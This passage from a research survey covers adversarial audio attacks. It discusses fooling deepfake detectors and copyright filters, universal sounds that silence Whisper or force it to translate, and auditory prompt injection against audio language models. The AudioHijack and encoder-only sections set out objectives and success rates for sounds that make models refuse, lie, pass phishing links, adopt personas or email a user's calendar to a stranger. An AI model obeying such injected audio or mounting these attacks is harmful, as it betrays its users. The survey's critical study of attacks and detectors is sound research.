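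Attackers may not need a computed perturbation. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) tested the commercial detector of their own company, Resemble AI, by searching for chains of everyday processing, such as compression, added noise, echoes and a simulated internet call. Some chains reliably reversed the detector's verdict while leaving the speech intelligible and the speaker recognisable. The company uses such chains to retrain the detector. They are arguably a bigger problem than gradient attacks for a detector meant to judge clips from phones and social media, because a fake may go through similar processing by accident.

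### Asking the detector for its reasons

Audio language models can explain why they judge a clip to be real or fake, which a court or newsroom may want to know. In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) tested whether these explanations are useful under attack. They fine-tuned five open models, including Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal, to comment on six aspects of a clip (such as intonation, speed, and breathing or other signs of life) before giving a verdict. The verdicts were 95.6% to 98.2% accurate on clips that had not been attacked.

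Some attacks changed the sound, with background noise or shifts in speed and pitch, while others changed the wording that a synthetic voice read. The sound changes are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because nobody optimised them against the models.

| | Sound changed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, verdict with reasons | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| Attack success, verdict only | About 34% | 71.8% |
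| Fall in the share of reasons that support the verdict | 14.2 points | 3.9 points |

Requiring the models to give reasons made them easier to fool with altered sound. The difference for altered wording could be due to chance. When the sound had changed, a model often listed signs of a fake and then called the clip real (last row). Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on these contradictions and related measures. It caught 78% of the altered clips, and 77% of its alarms were correct. They present the classifier as a fail-safe for when the model's verdict is wrong.

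That seems too hopeful, because the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 78% to 54% on explanations from models trained on a different set of synthetic examples. Even the best model answered only 49.4% of questions about acoustic details correctly, so an explanation that says a voice lacks breathing sounds may be a fluent guess. Altered wording can also produce a wrong verdict with reasons that support it.

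### Copyright matching

Getting a song past a copyright filter is easier than attacking a smart speaker, because the uploaded file goes straight to the server instead of being played aloud in a room. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) add in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* that most uploads are not protected, so the filter can't treat uncertain matches as infringing. An attacker therefore only needs to make the match uncertain.

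The commercial systems are secret, but the company behind the song-recognition app Shazam had published its method in 2003. The method computes a spectrogram and keeps only the positions of its peaks, the points louder than everything around them. These positions are the song's fingerprint, and a recording matches if enough of them agree. The researchers rebuilt a simple version as a small neural network so that they could compute gradients, and used it as the surrogate.

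Erasing the fingerprint of the surrogate itself was easy, since shifting each peak by one position is enough. Suppose neighbouring points have energies 2, 3, 5, 3, 2. Changing them to 2, 3, 4, 4.1, 2 moves the peak one place to the right and breaks the exact match. But a commercial matcher probably tolerates such small shifts, so the researchers demanded a larger one. For every peak in the original song, their attack tries to bring this penalty to zero:

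penalty = max(0, c − (loudest point in a wide window − loudest point in a narrow window))

Both windows are centred on the old peak. The penalty reaches zero only when some point outside the narrow window is louder than every point inside it by at least c, so the nearest peak must be some distance from the old one. In the example, the new peak is still inside a narrow window of three points, so the penalty stays at its full value. A "remix" version also moves the peaks towards those of another song, which makes the added sound more musical.

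They tested 30-second excerpts of two hit songs on AudioTag, a music recognition service, and on YouTube's Content ID. The table gives the largest change to any sample, with the song scaled to values between 0 and 1, and how far that change is below the song's peak if the song fills that range.

| Service | Attack | Random noise with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| AudioTag | 0.03 (−24 dB) | 0.12 (−12 dB) |
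| YouTube Content ID | 0.10 (−14 dB) | 0.32 (−4 dB) |

The remix version needed the same maximum change. Against AudioTag, the researchers describe the noise as small and not easily noticeable, though they ran no listening test. Against YouTube, they say it was quite noticeable, but the song remained easy to recognise. Optimising the noise gave the attacker a 10 to 12 dB advantage over random noise, but an uploader who doesn't mind a damaged song might do nearly as well with cruder changes. The researchers tested only two songs, and the results apply to the services as they were in 2019. They notified the affected companies before publishing.

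### Perturbing one's own voice

The same technique can protect people. Someone who posts a recording online can first add a perturbation that pushes its embedding away from their real voice:

choose a small δ that minimises similarity(embedding of x + δ, embedding of x)

Tools such as AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard protect a voice recording from cloning by adding a perturbation to it. A cloning program that extracts the speaker's identity from the protected recording produces a voice that doesn't resemble the owner's. Listeners notice little if the perturbation is quiet.

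The protector faces the same difficulties as an attacker. The perturbation has to work on a cloning program that the protector may never have seen. The cloner can also try to remove the perturbation before using the recording. Developers also use this approach, called purification, to defend their models. *De-AntiFake* (2025) tested how well existing purification methods undo the protection. After most of the weaker methods, only 4% to 22% of cloned clips passed a speaker verifier as the protected person, so the protection largely held. Simple transformations probably fail because they can't separate the perturbation from the details of the voice that cloning needs. WavePurifier, which works on a finer spectrogram, was significantly more effective.

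Voice cloners also gain an advantage over time. A bank can replace its speaker verifier after someone breaks it, but the protection on a posted recording can't be updated in copies people have already saved, so a cloner can try each new purifier on them. A cloner who finds a single unprotected clip of a few seconds, from a voicemail greeting or an old video, may not need to remove the protection at all.

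## One sound that works on many recordings, 2019–2026

A perturbation that protects a posted recording from voice cloning is made for that recording alone, and most attacks work the same way. Carlini and Wagner's method computes a new perturbation for every clip, so it cannot be used on a sentence that nobody has spoken yet. A universal perturbation avoids this limit because the attacker computes one sound in advance and applies it, unchanged, to recordings it was not built for.

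### One perturbation for many clips

An ordinary untargeted attack looks for the change that most raises the loss on one recording. A universal attack looks for a single change v that does so on average over a collection of training clips:

maximise the average, over clips j, of loss(xⱼ + v, yⱼ), with no sample of v larger than ε

where yⱼ is the correct output for clip xⱼ. Expectation over transformation takes a similar average, but over simulated rooms.

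At the same loudness, a universal perturbation v usually does less damage than an attack made for a single clip, because v can only use changes that work on many clips. Suppose that raising one sample by a unit adds 3 to the loss on clip A and subtracts 3 on clip B, while raising another sample adds 1 on both. An attack on clip A alone can raise both samples and add 4 to its loss. A universal attack can add only 1 to the average loss, by raising the second sample, because the effects of the first cancel out.

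Once the attacker has made the sound, using it on a new speaker takes no further computation. By contrast, Olivier and Raj computed a separate attack for each clip, and needed about two minutes on a data-centre graphics card to attack the medium-sized Whisper model with a typical clip. At that rate, 1,000 clips would take 33 hours.

Since the attacker will use v on new recordings, its success rate must be measured on clips that were not used in training. A much higher success rate on the training clips would mean that v had memorised them. This rarely happens, because half a second of sound at 16 kHz has only 8,000 numbers to adjust.

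### Speech recognisers and everyday sounds, 2019

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech with a method borrowed from image recognition. Their program builds a single sound, v, by going through 5,000 Common Voice clips one by one. If v doesn't already garble a clip's transcript, the program looks for a small extra change that does, adds it to v and cuts back any sample that exceeds the amplitude limit. The finished v lasts about nine seconds, and the attacker trims it for shorter clips.

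The researchers measured damage by character error rate, which is the number of letters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of DeepSpeech's transcript of the unaltered clip. They counted an attack as successful if this rate exceeded 50%. They then tested the same sounds on a second recogniser, based on the WaveNet network, that had not been used in the training.

| Largest change to a sample (16-bit units) | Peak relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
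|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB | 72.49% | 26.97% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80.47% | 31.18% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89.06% | 42.05% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88.24% | 63.28% |

All these figures are for clips that were not used to create v. At the limit of 300, the success rate on the training clips was almost the same, 89.52%, so v was not overfitted to them. Random noise with the same limit was far less effective. The loudness of v is close to the −31 dB of Carlini and Wagner's first attack, but this attacker cannot choose the words that the model transcribes.

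Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, extended the idea to targeted attacks on classifiers. They attacked convolutional networks that take the raw waveform, some trained on spoken commands and others on everyday sounds. For the latter they used UrbanSound8k, which, according to Abdoli (2021), in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Audio Classification*, contains 8,732 recordings in ten classes. In addition to a clip-by-clip method like that of Neekhara and colleagues, they tried one that works on a batch of clips at once and minimises

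loudness(v) + c · max(highest score among the other labels − score of the wanted label, −κ)

where loudness is the root-mean-square level of v in decibels and κ is a safety margin, as in FakeBob. This method succeeded in more than 85.0% of targeted attacks and 83.1% of untargeted ones. It had its clearest advantage when training clips were scarce, and could even produce successful attacks from a single clip. The perturbations also transferred to other networks to some extent, mainly in the untargeted case.

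Later universal perturbations could force a recogniser to write a specific sentence, according to *DUAP* (2026). But a sound that must cover the whole recording is poorly suited to live speech, as *GhostPrefix* (2026) points out. AdvPulse, a 2020 attack, used a sound shorter than a second that could start at any moment, but it was used only against speaker and command classifiers. Researchers found that a short sound played before the speech was enough to attack Whisper.

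### How Whisper writes a transcript

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 in five sizes, from 39 million parameters (tiny) to 1.55 billion (large). All but the largest also come in an English-only version. The model has two parts. The encoder takes a spectrogram of the recording and turns it into a series of representations, each of which reflects the surrounding sound as well as its own moment. The decoder writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the encoder's output and on everything written so far:

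P(text) = P(token 1 | sound, settings) × P(token 2 | sound, settings, token 1) × …

Whisper's vocabulary includes special tokens that represent settings and correspond to no sound. Before the decoder produces any text, the software gives it one token that marks the start, one that names the language and one that sets the task, which is either to transcribe the speech in its own language or to translate it into English. The English-only versions need only the start token. If the user doesn't specify a language, a multilingual model first detects it from the audio.

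Another special token, the end marker, stops the transcript. The decoder scores it alongside ordinary words at every step and finishes when the end marker is the most probable continuation, normally after the last word.

### Robust to noise, fragile under attack

Whisper handles noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents well because OpenAI trained it on a large amount of varied speech. Olivier and Raj tested whether this robustness extends to adversarial perturbations. They compared Whisper with a transformer trained only on LibriSpeech, from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain. They used projected gradient descent to compute a separate perturbation for each of 75 recordings.

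| Model | Word error rate, clean speech | With white noise as loud as the speech | With an adversarial perturbation at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain (165 million parameters) | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small (244 million) | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium (769 million) | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large (1.55 billion) | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

The SpeechBrain model and Whisper small are close in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer mistakes than the SpeechBrain model in white noise, but almost as many under attack. For the large Whisper model, a perturbation with 1/10,000 of the speech's power did slightly more damage than white noise as powerful as the speech. Olivier and Raj conclude that massive training data protected Whisper against random noise but not against adversarial noise. This holds for models of similar size. The larger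 Whisper models resisted the attack better, but getting a third of the words wrong still leaves a recogniser of little use.

The language detector was an easier target because, like a classifier, it makes one choice from a fixed list. Olivier and Raj used a perturbation at 45 dB to push that choice towards a wrong language, without targeting the rest of the transcription. In Whisper medium, the word error rate rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in the training data, and the output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the correct language and the wrong one. The attack did less damage in English and Italian, which are common in the training data.

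They also built a universal version, a 30-second perturbation meant to make any speech be classified as Serbian. They trained it on only 70 sentences, ten from each of seven languages. At about 40 dB, it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 percentage points in every language, including English.

### A sound that silences Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that makes the end marker the first thing Whisper writes. Carlini and Wagner had already found silence to be the easiest output to force, but they computed a new perturbation for every recording. Raina and colleagues wanted one sound s that an attacker could play before any speech:

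choose s to maximise the product, over training clips j, of P(first token = end marker | s followed by xⱼ)

The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. The researchers trained a separate one for each of eight Whisper models, using about five hours of LibriSpeech recordings, and counted an attack as successful if the model returned an empty transcript for an unseen clip. Besides LibriSpeech, the collections are TED talks, BBC broadcasts and a subset of Common Voice. The last two columns of the table cover only the multilingual models.

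| Size | Silenced, English-only model | Silenced, multilingual model | Lowest rate on three other speech collections | Silenced when translating from four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 94.2% to 99.9% |
| Base | 99.0% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 7.9% to 73.1% |
| Small | 98.6% | 98.7% | 93.5% | 39.2% to 65.7% |
| Medium | 99.5% | 97.8% | 95.2% | 10.5% to 50.7% |

The experiments did not include the large model. A random sound of the same length had no effect. Training for the medium model took 8.4 hours on one graphics card. An attacker who corrupts recordings one by one, taking two minutes per clip, would exceed that time after about 250 clips.

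The sounds worked almost as well on new kinds of speech as on LibriSpeech, but much less reliably when Whisper was translating. They had been trained on English speech with Whisper set to transcribe, while the translation test used French, German, Russian or Korean speech, so the results do not show whether the change of language or the change of task weakened the attack.

The few LibriSpeech clips that the sound failed to silence were long. For the medium model, they averaged 43 words, compared with 17 for the silenced clips, and their transcripts still lost nearly half the words. LibriSpeech test clips last about six seconds on average. Whisper processes longer audio in 30-second windows, so one sound at the start of an hour-long podcast would probably silence only the first window.

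Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is short and quieter than speech, but they did not test this with listeners, and it may be audible. They limited each sample to 0.02 of the format's maximum, or about 655 units, which is above the 500 that *WaveGuard* calls fairly perceptible. The sound also comes before the speech, so the speech does not mask it. They expect it to resemble static, and a listener would probably hear a brief hiss and ignore it. Shorter or quieter versions failed more often, especially on the larger and the multilingual models.

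An attacker could use such a sound to get hateful speech past a moderation system that checks transcripts, and a speaker could use one to keep a private recording from being transcribed automatically. Both would need to know which Whisper model is in use, because the sounds did not transfer between models. The success rate was 0% when sounds computed for the tiny model were tested on the base, small and medium models, and when sounds computed for the medium model were tested on the smaller ones.

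Raina and colleagues trace this to the end marker. The word "zoo" has the same sound whichever model processes it, so its neighbours in each model's vocabulary are similar-sounding fragments such as "Z" and "j". The end marker has no sound, so each model can place it somewhere different. To test this, they measured how far a token's position relative to ordinary words shifts between two models. They expected that one sound could silence both models only if the end marker's shift was within two standard deviations of the average for real words.

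In five of the six pairs of English-only models, the end marker shifted too far, as the explanation predicts. In four of the six multilingual pairs, the shift stayed within the threshold but the sounds still failed to transfer, so the explanation is incomplete. Sounds trained on several English-only models at once silenced up to two of them.

### Translation on demand

Silencing a model is a crude attack that the victim may notice. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used the same method to change Whisper's task instead. They recorded the medium-sized model's English translations of French speech, then set the model to transcribe and computed a sound that made those translations as probable as possible. The sound again had to work when placed before any clip.

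| Version | Length | Limit on each sample (1 = loudest the format allows) | Average probability that the output is English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| Middle | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| Strong | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% |

The strong sound made Whisper translate nearly every time, and the translations were about as good as in its ordinary translation mode. But the limit on the sound's amplitude is twice the largest value an audio file normally holds, so it hardly restricts loudness. Five seconds of loud noise before a speech would alert anyone listening. Only the weak version is as quiet as the silencing sound, and it worked on fewer than half of the clips.

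The strong attack also reached 95% or more with German, Russian and Korean, though the translations were worse. Under the attack, Whisper began its translations of 167 Russian clips with "however, it is clear that", which appeared in the translation of only one clip without the attack. The optimisation apparently produced a sound that Whisper treats partly as words.

Each attack either switched a clip to English or left it in French, and a stronger sound switched more clips. Part of this all-or-nothing pattern comes from the measure, since a program that detects the language of a finished sentence rarely labels it half English. But translation quality jumped at the same point. This is probably because, after a few English words, more English is the most likely continuation.

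### Why one token is enough

An attacker can silence Whisper by making its first output token the end marker, because the software then stops and transcribes none of the speech that follows. Making it write a false ten-word sentence requires controlling at least ten tokens.

DeepSpeech does not have this weakness because it has no token that ends the transcript. An attacker has to suppress its output frame by frame, and a half-second noise at the beginning would leave most later frames unchanged. Whisper's decoder has access to the whole clip, including the attacker's sound, before it chooses its first token. Raina and colleagues measured how strongly that choice depended on each part of the input. In the tiny model, the choice was about 170 times more sensitive to the added sound than to the speech when the attack worked, and more sensitive to the speech when it failed.

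The end marker is also easier to trigger than a word. The training data pairs the token for "zoo" with real pronunciations, so any sound that makes Whisper write "zoo" is likely to resemble the word. The end marker has no such pairing with a particular sound, so the optimiser can use any sound that raises the marker's probability.

The task token is weak for a different reason. The decoder receives it as one input among others and follows it only because it learned to in training. Nothing in the software prevents the decoder from writing English when the token is set for French, so a strong enough signal in the sound can outweigh the setting without changing it.

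### Live speech and a language model's guesses

A universal sound ignores what the victim is saying. An attacker in the same room could do better by listening first, but has to add the perturbation before hearing the words it is meant to corrupt. *Hearing the Unspoken* proposes to fill this gap with a language model, in four steps:

1. The attacker records the first one to four seconds of a sentence.
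2. A speech recogniser transcribes them.
3. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, guesses up to 15 tokens of what comes next.
4. A small network turns the recorded sound, the transcript and the guess into a three-second perturbation for the speech that follows.

The target was wav2vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser. The perturbations had 1/100 of the speech's power, an SNR of 20 dB. The researchers simulated the scene by adding the perturbations to files rather than playing them through a loudspeaker. For comparison, they trained a universal perturbation and a version of their network that received only the sound. The table gives word error rates averaged over the four listening times. The rate on clean speech was 2%.

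| Attack | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Network with the sound only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Network with the sound and the predicted text | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |

The best result, 35.63%, came after one second of listening with no delay. But the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce a perturbation, so a real attacker's results would fall between the last two columns. There, using the predicted text beats the universal perturbation by only about five percentage points.

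It is also doubtful that the attack works because of the guesses themselves. Replacing the guess with a transcript of the words actually spoken lowered the average with no delay from 27.9% to 17.9%. If the attack depended on knowing what comes next, the transcript should have worked better than a guess. The paper acknowledges that the forecast does not have to match the speech and attributes the benefit to having a text input. Beating projected gradient descent doesn't prove much either. That baseline had access to the entire recording and should have done at least as well, so it was probably far from its best.

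### Tests on newer recognisers, 2025–2026

Recent work on universal sounds has mostly tried to make them more selective or more widely useful. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) aims to suppress only part of Whisper's output, which a user is less likely to notice than an empty transcript. *DUAP* looks for one perturbation that both corrupts the transcript and defeats speaker recognition. *GhostPrefix* returns to sounds played before the speech and removes the need to time them precisely.

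Transfer between models is still the main obstacle. *Hearing the Unspoken* found almost no transfer from CTC recognisers to Whisper, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports more in the opposite direction. Its attack alters the features that a self-supervised network extracts from speech, rather than adding a signal to the waveform, and a neural vocoder then generates a new recording from the altered features. Recordings made to mislead Whisper small also misled the tiny and large models and two CTC recognisers on which most other attacks failed. This attack needs a new computation for each clip, and the vocoder regenerates all of the speech, so its success doesn't show that a quiet universal sound would transfer as well.

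Some audio language models now use Whisper's encoder to process sound. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) trains a universal perturbation against the encoder in one of them, Qwen2-Audio, to make the model produce a chosen response.

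## Audio language models made to obey hidden sounds, 2023–2026

An audio language model, unlike Whisper, may be able to operate other software, so an attacker who controls a recording can aim for more than a false transcript. In auditory prompt injection, sound from a third party makes the model follow instructions that its user never gave.

### How sound and text become one input

A language model computes with vectors, one for each text token. To let it process sound, developers have to turn a recording into vectors of the same kind. Chen and colleagues, who presented the AudioHijack attack on 13 audio language models in 2026, distinguish three designs.

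In the discrete-token design, an encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, and the program replaces that list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The entry's number is an audio token, and the language model has an expanded vocabulary that includes these tokens as well as words. SpeechGPT and GLM-4-Voice use this design. In the continuous-feature design, a small network called an adapter converts the encoder's output directly into the language model's vectors, without a codebook. Qwen2-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral use this design, and Kimi-Audio combines the two. Continuous features keep more acoustic detail than tokens but are less compact.

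All three designs give the language model one long sequence that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the recording. The model predicts each new token from everything before it, and nothing in the calculation marks the recording as material to analyse. The recording is often an instruction itself, as in a voice chat, where a spoken question passes through the same encoder as a song that the user wants identified. The model therefore has to learn from training which sounds to obey. Text-only language models have the same weakness when they process a web page or an email that contains instructions.

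### Putting words into the reply

The obvious attack, mixing a spoken command into the recording, works only on models that follow spoken instructions, and the user can hear the command. An attacker could also try to move the recording's vectors towards those of a written instruction. According to Chen and colleagues, this is unreliable because sound and text vectors occupy different regions of the vector space.

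In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues computed sounds that made a model include the attacker's instruction in its own reply. Because a chat model receives its earlier replies as part of the next input, the planted instruction can steer the rest of the conversation. Chen and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept, with case studies on two models and audible perturbations of unlimited size.

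AudioHijack uses the same route. The attacker chooses a target reply t and looks for a recording that makes it likely:

minimise loss(reply of the model to x′ and c, t), with x′ close to the original recording x

where x′ is the altered recording and c is the user's request. The target can be a refusal, a false claim or a link. It can also be a tool call. Voice agents have software that watches the reply for text in a set format that names a tool, such as a web search, and supplies its settings. When such text appears, the software runs the tool, so an attacker who controls the reply controls the action.

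The attacker in this scenario has the model's parameters but can alter only the recording. The attacker doesn't know whether the victim will ask an assistant to summarise a podcast, transcribe a meeting or name a piece of music, or whether the request will be spoken or written. More research uses sound to get past a model's safety training, but in that research the attacker is usually the user and has little reason to hide the sound.

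### The three obstacles

The first obstacle is the codebook. If the encoder describes a stretch of sound by the single number 0.42, and the codebook has entries at 0.30 and 0.60, the program picks 0.30, the nearer one. Raising 0.42 to 0.44 doesn't change the token, but raising it past 0.45 changes the token to the one for 0.60. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to tell which changes to the sound would help. Carlini and Wagner dealt with MP3 compression by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, but that fails here because the encoder's vectors and the language model's vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

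Chen and colleagues instead give every codebook entry a share that shrinks with its distance. With one sharpness setting, the two entries get 65% and 35% at 0.42, and 55% and 45% at 0.44, so the small step now changes the shares. The program also adds random noise to the choice, to imitate drawing a token at random. It computes the reply from the actual tokens and uses the shares only to compute the gradient.

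The second obstacle is the unknown request. A language model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much the token contributes to the next one. When Chen and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks, the successful recordings had received more attention, while in the failures the attention had shifted to an unfamiliar request. They therefore optimised each recording over 100 different requests at once, which is expectation over transformation with requests in place of rooms. They also added a term that is zero once the recording receives enough attention:

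attention loss = max(κ − attention to the recording, 0)

where κ is the required minimum.

The third obstacle is audibility. They reused the echo-like filters of *AdvReverb* and penalized differences from an ordinary echoing copy of the recording. The complete objective is the loss for the target reply plus this penalty and the attention loss, which are weighted separately.

### Thirteen models and six kinds of misbehaviour

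Chen and colleagues made the models claim to hear nothing, refuse ordinary requests, state falsehoods, pass on phishing links, adopt another persona or misuse tools. For each target reply, they altered a 15-second recording using 100 requests and tested it on 100 others. They counted how often the target text appeared word for word. For every misbehaviour except tool misuse, they also had three commercial language models judge whether the reply showed it.

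Across those five kinds, the misbehaviour rate averaged 84% to 94% over all 13 models. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens. GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which also use tokens, have more than 16,300 each, so an attacker has many more ways to change what the language model receives. The explanation is plausible, but SpeechGPT was the only model with so few tokens, and it may differ in other ways that matter. Two other models were somewhat resistant to planted falsehoods because they tended to correct them later in the same reply.

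Only three models supported tools. The attacks made them run a web search, download a file, or read the user's calendar and email its contents to someone else. The calendar attack needs two tool calls in a row, and it worked in 95% of trials on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The headline range of 79% to 96% comes from the tool tests, and both ends are averages over only three models. The 79% is for the calendar attack and the 96% is for one version of the web search. Across all 13 models, the range is 84% to 94%, including SpeechGPT's low scores.

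On Voxtral-Mini, Chen and colleagues tested how much the attention loss and training on varied requests each helped when the user's request was unknown. Recordings optimised for one pair of requests, one written and one spoken, succeeded on unseen requests in 18% to 65% of trials, depending on the misbehaviour, while those optimised over many requests succeeded in more than 77%. The attention loss added 11 to 33 percentage points for the single-pair recordings but only 1 to 14 for the others, so most of the benefit came from training on varied requests. With only 20 training requests, the success rate was still at least 64%.

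The attack is less effective when only a small share of the audio is altered. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made Gemma-3n, the smallest model, output that it heard nothing in 97% of trials. In a ten-minute clip, the rate fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. Computing the sound on two data-centre graphics cards took from 32 minutes for the shortest clip to 107 minutes for the longest.

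### Three commercial models

Many companies sell access to models whose parameters they have also published, or to close relatives of such models. Chen and colleagues used published models to attack three commercial ones: a Phi-4 model on Microsoft's Azure service and two versions of Voxtral sold by Mistral. They computed the sounds on local copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent them to the commercial models as files. They had no matching copy of Voxtral Small, so they used the sounds made for Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model.

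| Misbehaviour | Phi-4 on Azure | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States falsehoods | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures are probably somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues sent 50 trials per misbehaviour, all of which had already worked on the local copy. An attacker can choose recordings this way but can't choose the victim's request. The phishing result for Voxtral Small is low because the model has to give the exact link, whereas a refusal can take many forms.

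The tests were also narrower than the paper's phrase "commercial voice agents" suggests. The researchers called the companies' models directly and supplied the tool definitions themselves, so no customer's calendar or mailbox was at risk. Chen told *IEEE Spectrum* that closed models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack because little is public about their design, according to a repost in AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026).

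### Were the sounds inaudible?

The press reported the attack in May 2026, mostly as a story about inaudible sounds. Futurism called them "completely undetectable to the human ear" and described a scenario in which a background video takes over a smart speaker. The Independent's headline, *Inaudible background sounds in videos could be used to hack smart speakers* (2026), made both claims, as did the title of an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026). The text of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* is more careful than its title and describes the changes to the audio as "nearly imperceptible".

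Chen and colleagues tested neither claim. Their ethics statement says that no human subjects took part in the experiments, so their evidence consists of computed scores, not listening tests. The average SNR was between 28.6 and 30.1 dB, depending on the kind of sound, but this was measured against a copy that already had the room's echo. If the echo carried a tenth of the recording's power, the SNR against the untouched recording would be around 10 dB, even if the attacker changed nothing else.

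Using the echoing copy as the reference is defensible, because a victim has no untouched copy and may take the echo for that of an ordinary room. The comparison supports the claim that the sound is unsuspicious, which is weaker than the claim that it is inaudible. Even against the echoing copy, the speech scored only 3.16 out of 4.5 on PESQ, so some of the change beyond the echo is probably audible. The sounds are also within the range of human hearing, unlike the ultrasonic commands in *DolphinAttack*.

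The smart-speaker claim has even less support. Every test used sound files, and Chen and colleagues leave real devices to future work. Attacks played aloud may well be possible, however. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) describes background noise that, when played over the air, injected general commands into an audio language model or degraded its replies.

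Microsoft told *IEEE Spectrum*, in a statement that Futurism reprints, that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that in practice developers build models into applications and can use Microsoft's tools and guidance to add further protection. Mistral did not reply. Microsoft's description of the tests is accurate, and Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation show that checking before a risky action can help. But in the statement Microsoft left protection to each developer and named no measure that would have stopped the attack.

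### Four ways to catch AudioHijack

As a first defense, Chen and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, with one example of an ordinary exchange and one of an injection. On Voxtral-Mini, this reduced the success rate of existing attack recordings by less than 7 percentage points, except for attacks meant to produce refusals or phishing links, where it helped more.

They next asked the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean recordings. It did best on openly malicious replies and almost never caught a false refusal or a claim to hear nothing, since such replies still look like answers to the request.

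Another detector hid some of the audio tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Adversarial audio should be brittle, so hiding tokens should affect its predictions differently than it does for clean audio. The equal error rate was 21% to 36%, depending on the share of tokens hidden, which is too high for a security product. Distorting the sound itself, as *WaveGuard* does, was little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that such distortions don't remove an echo-like change.

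The best detector relied on the fact that AudioHijack draws a model's attention towards the recording. For every part of the model, Chen and colleagues subtracted the attention given to the request from the attention given to the recording, then trained a simple classifier on the differences. The classifier caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

An attacker who knows about the detector can lower the minimum attention that the attack requires. When Chen and colleagues did this, the share of attacks caught fell from 93% to 69% and the share of alarms that were correct fell to 90%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. This is a mild test because the attacker changed only one setting. A more determined attacker could add the detector's score to the attack's objective.

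Even with the original figures, the detector would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If half the test recordings were attacks, the figures imply false alarms on about 1.9% of clean recordings. At that rate, if one recording in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

### Attacking the encoder alone

AudioHijack needs the parameters of the whole model, but many developers combine a public audio encoder with a private language model. The attack on Qwen2-Audio in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* suits such models.

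The attacker has a text-to-speech program say the wanted sentence, runs it through the encoder and stores the resulting vectors, one for each frame. A single universal perturbation δ then has to make any other recording produce similar vectors:

minimise the average, over recordings x and frames i, of [1 − similarity(vector i of x + δ, vector i of the wanted sentence)]

The method uses cosine similarity, as in speaker verification. Because the target is the encoding of a sound, the method avoids the gap between sound and text that Chen and colleagues describe. The optimisation leaves out the language model, which halved the memory needed and made each round 3.7 times faster than optimising through the whole model. At that speed, the full 30,000 rounds would take about an hour on one workstation graphics card.

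The paper reports the share of 1,000 recordings in each collection for which the model output the target sentence. The perturbations came from other recordings of read speech.

| Wanted sentence | Speech in three English accents | Read speech | One-second spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wake phrase | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% |
| A command to open a door | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| A threat to delete data | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% |

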